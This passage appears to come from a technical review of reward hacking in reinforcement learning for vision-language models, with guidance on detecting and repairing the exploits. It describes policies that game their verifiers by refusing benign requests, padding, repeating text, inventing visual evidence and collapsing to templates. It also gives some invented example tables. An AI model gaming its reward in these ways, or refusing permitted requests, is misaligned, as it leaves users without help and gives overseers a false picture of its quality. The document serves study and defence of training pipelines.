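R2 then adds 3√*c*, where *c* is the share of the words in a reference response that also appear in the policy's response. Both rewards subtract 0.01 per word and 0.3 for very repetitive text, and add 0.1 for responses longer than five words.

R1 rewards a policy for refusing every request. Of the 649 training requests, 234 are risky, so if we ignore length, always refusing earns an average of 0.36 × 3 − 0.64 × 1.5, or about +0.12, while always answering earns −0.12. R1 also gives any answer to a benign request the same 1.5 points before adjusting for length. After the adjustment, a vague six-word reply earns 1.54 and a useful 60-word answer earns 1.00. Under R2, a policy that always refuses loses most of the keyword term, because most of the reference responses are answers rather than refusals.

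R3 adds a check of visual evidence to R2. One version uses a list of about 19 things visible in each image, which a model prepared in advance. It adds points for mentioning them and subtracts points for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference response. Suppose a response has 20 content words, none from the list and four also missing from the reference response. Adding five nouns from the list raises the reward by about 0.40, even if they are irrelevant to the request. The other version replaces the bonus and penalty with a judgement from Qwen3-VL-235B on whether the image supports the response.

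### Two measures of hacking

The oracle is also Qwen3-VL-235B. It receives the image, the request, the risk label, the reference response and the policy's response, and decides whether the response is hacking. Its criteria include refusing without need, ignoring the request and giving a short stock refusal. The reward hacking rate (RHR) is the share of responses that it classifies this way. The newly rewarded failure rate (NRFR) is the same share among responses that earn a higher training reward than the imitation-trained model's response to the same request:

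$$\mathrm{RHR} = P(\text{hacking}), \qquad \mathrm{NRFR} = P(\text{hacking} \mid r_{\mathrm{after}} > r_{\mathrm{before}})$$

The following eight cases are invented.

| Request | Reward before | Reward after | Hacking before | Hacking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | No | No |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Yes | No |
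| 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | No | No |

After training, four of the eight responses show reward hacking, so RHR is 50%. The reward rose for requests 1 to 5, and three of those five responses show hacking, so NRFR is 60%. When NRFR exceeds RHR, reward gains are concentrated on responses that show hacking. Yao and colleagues found this in several settings and concluded that training was creating new failures.

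NRFR alone doesn't establish that. The response to request 3 was already hacking before training, but it still counts towards NRFR. If every hacking response were like this one, NRFR could be high even though training had created no failures. A stricter measure would count only responses that were acceptable before training, which gives two out of five, or 40%, in the example. The oracle would also have to judge the earlier responses, which doubles the number of calls.

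### How reward design and model size affected hacking

The table shows the hacking rates on 320 benign and risky test requests.

| Parameters | R1 (label only) | R2 (reference response) | R3 (keyword evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Comparing responses with a reference response reduced hacking at every model size. Assuming the results are independent, the reduction was about 4.6 standard errors for the smallest model and 2.3 for the largest. Larger models also hacked less under each reward.

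The hacking rate does not capture all of the damage. The oracle also scored each response from 0 to 10 alongside the imitation-trained model's response. With R1, 54.9% of the largest model's responses scored lower than the imitation-trained model's, three times its hacking rate. The penalty on words may explain part of this, since a policy can increase its R1 reward by cutting useful detail from an answer. With R2, the share was 26.4%, and the average score rose slightly. However, the oracle's prompt identified which response came from the trained model, so these comparisons were not blind.

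Including ambiguous requests raised the hacking rate by 3 to 6 points with R1 and R2. The rate reached 48.1% for the smallest model with R1. Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to flaws in the rewards near the boundary between safe and unsafe requests. But they also added ambiguous requests to the test set, so part of the increase may come from a harder test.

A separate stress test compared training algorithms using a reward that gave 5 points for one exact refusal sentence and −1 for most other responses, whatever the request. GRPO had a hacking rate of 48% to 53% for models with up to 8 billion parameters. The rate was 67% to 68% for RLOO, which compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. For DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the rate fell from 67.2% for the smallest model to 45.5% at 8 billion parameters. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when a reward may be unreliable.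 But at 2 billion parameters GRPO was also the slowest of the three to gain reward, and training lasted only two passes through the data, so GRPO may have delayed the exploit rather than prevented it.

### Whether verifier reliability explains the results for visual evidence

The keyword check raised the hacking rate by 2.2 to 3.4 points over R2 at every model size. On chart questions, adding a check by Qwen3-VL-235B lowered the rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable, and that an unreliable check is harmful.

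The increase from the keyword check is small, at 7 to 11 of the 320 responses. The difference at each size is at most about 1.1 standard errors. The average difference over the four sizes is about 1.7 standard errors, again treating the results as independent. Harm is plausible because the increase appears at every size and the check creates an incentive to add nouns, but confirming it would require repeated runs.

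The comparison between verifiers is weaker still, because the two checks were used on different tasks. The model judge might have lowered hacking less on the safety task than it did on charts, or the keyword check might have worked on charts. The chart judge and the oracle were also the same model, so the oracle would miss any of the judge's errors that the policy exploited. The oracle's criteria for hacking on the safety task don't mention invented visual evidence, which R3 was meant to reduce. A fair test would train policies with each verifier on each task and have people or an unrelated model judge the results.

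The chart experiment that rewarded format alone is easier to interpret. Its reward grew 4.7-fold while accuracy grew 1.1-fold, but these ratios exaggerate the contrast because a model that starts at 60% accuracy can improve at most 1.7-fold. The gain in accuracy per unit of reward gained is a better comparison. It was 0.724 to 0.769 for rewards that checked the answer and 0.172 for the format reward, so most of the increase in the format reward came without a gain in accuracy.

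### A reward for length

Models can also exploit a reward for something that usually accompanies good work. In *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to get Qwen2-VL-2B-Instruct to reason for longer about spatial questions. They gave it 1 point for a correct answer, 1 for using the required format, and 0.001 for every token. Responses grew much longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

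One question was about a giraffe's position relative to a person. The response first placed the giraffe in the foreground and the person behind it. It then listed where the giraffe was not, such as above or below the person, and repeated such statements until it reached the token limit.

The bonus can cause this because GRPO magnifies small reward differences within a group. Under the paper's 700-token limit, length can add at most 0.7 points, less than a right answer. But if all eight answers are right and well formatted, and four have 100 tokens and four have 110, the longer responses get an advantage of +1 and the shorter ones get −1, the same as right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. Length can therefore determine the whole update on any question where the answers are all right or all wrong.

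The giraffe response apparently never reached a final answer. If so, it earned at most 0.7 points, less than the 1.1 points for a correctly formatted wrong answer of 100 tokens. The policy had lengthened its text beyond the point where extra length raised its reward.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Suitability of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning to Visual Tasks*, describe this exploit and tried to prevent it by limiting the bonus. For a response of *L* tokens, theirs is

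$$R_{\mathrm{length}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(L-100)}}$$

The length bonus rises from 0.007 at 95 tokens to 0.993 at 105, so a policy can gain by padding an 80-token response to 105 tokens but gains almost nothing more by writing 700. With this bonus, Qwen2.5-VL-7B became less accurate at naming aircraft types and more accurate on spatial questions. Chen and colleagues suggest that recognising an object doesn't benefit from long reasoning.

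### Exploits grouped by verifier error

Grouping exploits by the verifier error they use shows what a repair has to change. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), which trained a model to name the emotions a person shows, is a clear case of padding. The reward ignored synonyms, so extra words brought no penalty and each one was another chance to match the reference. The model learned to list many emotions. To counter this, *AffectGPT-RL* multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of emotion words.

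| Exploit | Verifier error | A known case | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answers | It looks for a contradiction, not a specific value | The GLM policy answered "a correct number between 0 and 10" | Answers without exactly one value, and hedging phrases |
| Omission | It penalises false claims more than missing facts | Captions became shorter in the *ClaimDiff-RL* runs with judge ratings | Length and number of claims |
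| Padding | It counts matches but not surplus items | The policy in *AffectGPT-RL* listed many emotions | Number of items or claims |
| Repetition | It counts text without checking that it adds anything | The giraffe response repeated the same statements | Share of distinct phrases |
| Invented evidence | It doesn't compare the cited evidence with the image | A policy answered a chart question correctly but made up its evidence | Claims that the oracle finds false |
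| Fixed templates | It rewards the same text for different images | CapRL's policy collapsed to ":description" under one judge | Similarity of outputs for different images |

A template can also be a set of coordinates. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes policies that always draw a box one pixel wide or around the whole image, because some location rewards give such boxes high scores. An output can also combine several errors, as when a policy adds invented objects to a long list.

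### Why the training log isn't enough

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no method, including looking for unusual patterns in the rewards, can guarantee finding such exploits from the training record alone. Suppose the policy answers "4" to a question about bicycles and the verifier accepts it. The log contains the same text and the same reward whether the photograph shows four bicycles or five. Every later update is also the same, so collecting more of these records can't show which number is correct.

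The proof treats every accepted answer as possibly wrong. In practice, someone reading the log can recognise that ":description" is not a caption, but they are using knowledge about correctness that the verifier didn't have. To catch a fluent answer with the wrong count, they would need to check the photograph.

Let *p* be the share of outputs that the verifier accepts and *q* the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. If the verifier accepts every right output, as Moya and colleagues assume, accuracy is

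$$p(1-q)$$

The reward measures only how often the verifier accepts an answer. If the acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 30% to 50%, the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct falls from 42% to 40%.

They demonstrated a much larger gap with a small language model. The task was to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were right. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the outputs, but only 2.2% were correct. The experiment made the exploit easy to find, since 30% of the examples the model had first learned from contained it.

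### What to log and how often to check

For every rollout, the system should save the full text, its length before any truncation, each part of the reward before weighting, and which stage of the verifier accepted it. *CoRe* (2026), a paper on rewriting queries for a video search service, shows why the original length matters. The policy added clauses that named several possible meanings of a query, but the system cut each rewrite at a maximum length before scoring it, so the reward didn't reflect anything past that limit.

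A program can compute most of the counts in the table of exploits for every rollout. It should also list phrases that have become more common among the highest-scoring outputs. A phrase that went from appearing in 0.1% of outputs to 5% would be obvious in this list, even if it didn't appear in a small sample given to the oracle.

How often the oracle should check depends on how fast exploits spread. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) measured this by adding 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a text response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. They dated the start of hacking to the step at which two signals had both passed a threshold: the gap between the scores with and without the bonus, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

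Hacking occurred in six of eight runs and started anywhere between step 68 and step 478. In five of the six, the feature became at least 40% more frequent over the next 100 steps. Hacking tended to start earlier when the feature had been more common in good responses than in bad ones early in training. Harmless features that are more common in good responses are therefore worth monitoring.

These results suggest checking about every 25 steps, because an exploit could spread widely between checks 100 steps apart. With 300 accepted outputs per check, a 500-step run needs 6,000 oracle calls, which is under 5% of its rollouts at 256 per step. The oracle should be a different model from both the judge and the policy, and people should check some of its verdicts against the images.

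### When to stop a run

The next table shows every fourth check from an invented run. The oracle examines 300 accepted outputs at each check.

| Step | Accepted by the verifier | Accepted outputs that are wrong | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% | 47% |
| 100 | 62% | 8% | 57% |
| 200 | 70% | 12% | 62% |
| 300 | 80% | 25% | 60% |
| 400 | 92% | 50% | 46% |

Estimated accuracy first falls at step 300, but by less than its margin of error. The rise in the wrong share from 12% to 25% is a clearer warning sign, because it is about four standard errors.

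If a verifier has constant error rates and accepts right outputs more often than wrong ones, the wrong share falls as acceptance rises. If the wrong share and acceptance both rise on the same set of questions, the error rates must have changed, most likely because of exploitation.

A reasonable rule is to pause the run when acceptance is rising and the wrong share is at least three standard errors above its lowest earlier value. A threshold of two standard errors would give too many false alarms, about two by chance alone over 20 checks on each of five question types. The designer also needs to check a small sample of rejected outputs, because if the verifier starts rejecting right answers, accuracy can change without affecting these figures.

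For captions, the oracle should count false claims and missing facts separately. Omissions grew in the *ClaimDiff-RL* runs with judge ratings, and a single score could have hidden this. If either count clearly rises while the reward is increasing, that is a reason to pause and decide whether the trade-off is acceptable.

### Repairing the verifier

After pausing training, the designer should find the accepted outputs that the oracle judged wrong, identify what they share and write a check for it. *CoRe* traced its exploit to two causes and added a penalty for each, one for exceeding a target length and one for reaching the cut-off. A penalty on length below the cut-off would not have stopped the policy from writing past it.

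The new check has to pass the audit again, with the exploit added to the set of deliberately bad outputs. Rescoring rollouts saved before the exploit appeared shows whether the new check also rejects correct answers. For example, a new rule against ranges is too broad if it lowers the reward for many good answers about partly hidden bicycles.

After the verifier is repaired, training should resume from a checkpoint saved before the wrong share rose. If every rollout for a question used the exploit by step 400, the repaired verifier would reject them all, and GRPO would get no learning signal from that question. An earlier checkpoint still produces some genuine attempts.

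### Countermeasures and their costs

A second verifier helps against exploitation only if it can reject answers the first one accepts. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, the second verifier could only add acceptances. It recovered right answers and increased training time by about a quarter, but it also gave the policy another verifier to exploit. Suppose two verifiers each wrongly accept 5% of wrong answers and wrongly reject 5% of right ones, independently. Requiring both to accept lowers false acceptances to 0.25% and raises false rejections to 9.75%. This requirement gives no protection against a phrase that makes both verifiers accept a wrong answer.

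A large model also makes experiments expensive. *Claim-Level Rubric Rewards for Video Caption Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used Qwen3-VL-235B to split every caption into claims during training, and did not search systematically for good reward settings because of the cost of these calls.

Yao and colleagues suggest gates, such as PEARL's, as an alternative to adding points for evidence, though they didn't test one. PEARL's gate improved its results when combined with the weight, but it needs extra rollouts for the checklist and skips training on questions whose images the policy can't yet read.

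Length limits have better evidence, but the right limit depends on the goal. *BalCapRL* withholds reward from captions whose length relative to a reference caption is outside a set range. This gave more balanced results than a penalty that grows steadily with the deviation. Allowing longer captions generally raised scores on the CaptionQA and DCScore benchmarks but lowered them on CapArena. The video study with claim-level rewards instead limits the number of claims relative to the reference, which discourages extra claims but not extra words.

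The penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the exploits described here. Yao and colleagues' GRPO runs used a coefficient β of 0.04, and so did the set-up that Zhou and colleagues describe. Neither study reports the same runs without the penalty, so it may have slowed the exploits. The objective that the penalty belongs to shows its limits. Leaving aside GRPO's normalisation, the best policy is

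$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{v(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a right answer and an exploit earn the same reward, training leaves their relative frequency unchanged. If the exploit earns 0.2 more, its frequency relative to the right answer grows by a factor of e⁵, or about 148, when the penalty coefficient β is 0.04. Raising β to 0.4 reduces that factor to 1.6 but would also prevent much of the learning. On a question that the starting model answers correctly 5% of the time, perfect rewards of 0 and 1 would then raise accuracy to only 39%.

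Replacing the questions during training should help when a policy has learned which facts they cover, though Xing and colleagues did not test this. More questions per image barely improved CapRL's results, so a larger fixed pool probably adds little. New criteria like RubiCap's have a moderate cost of little more than a cent per image. The designer also has to keep one set of questions unchanged, because a change in reward could otherwise come from the new questions rather than from the policy.

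Oracle verdicts can also correct the updates directly. Moya and colleagues reduced the probability of outputs that the verifier had accepted but an audit had found wrong, and adjusted this correction so that it didn't slow the growth of the verifier's reward. On the digit task, auditing every accepted output raised accuracy to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them still gave 95.2%, compared with 2.2% for GRPO alone. These audits were always right, which is unrealistic for photographs. Human audits would also take a lot of time. In a run with 128,000 rollouts and 60% acceptance, auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs would mean checking 19,200 of them, which would take 160 hours at 30 seconds each.
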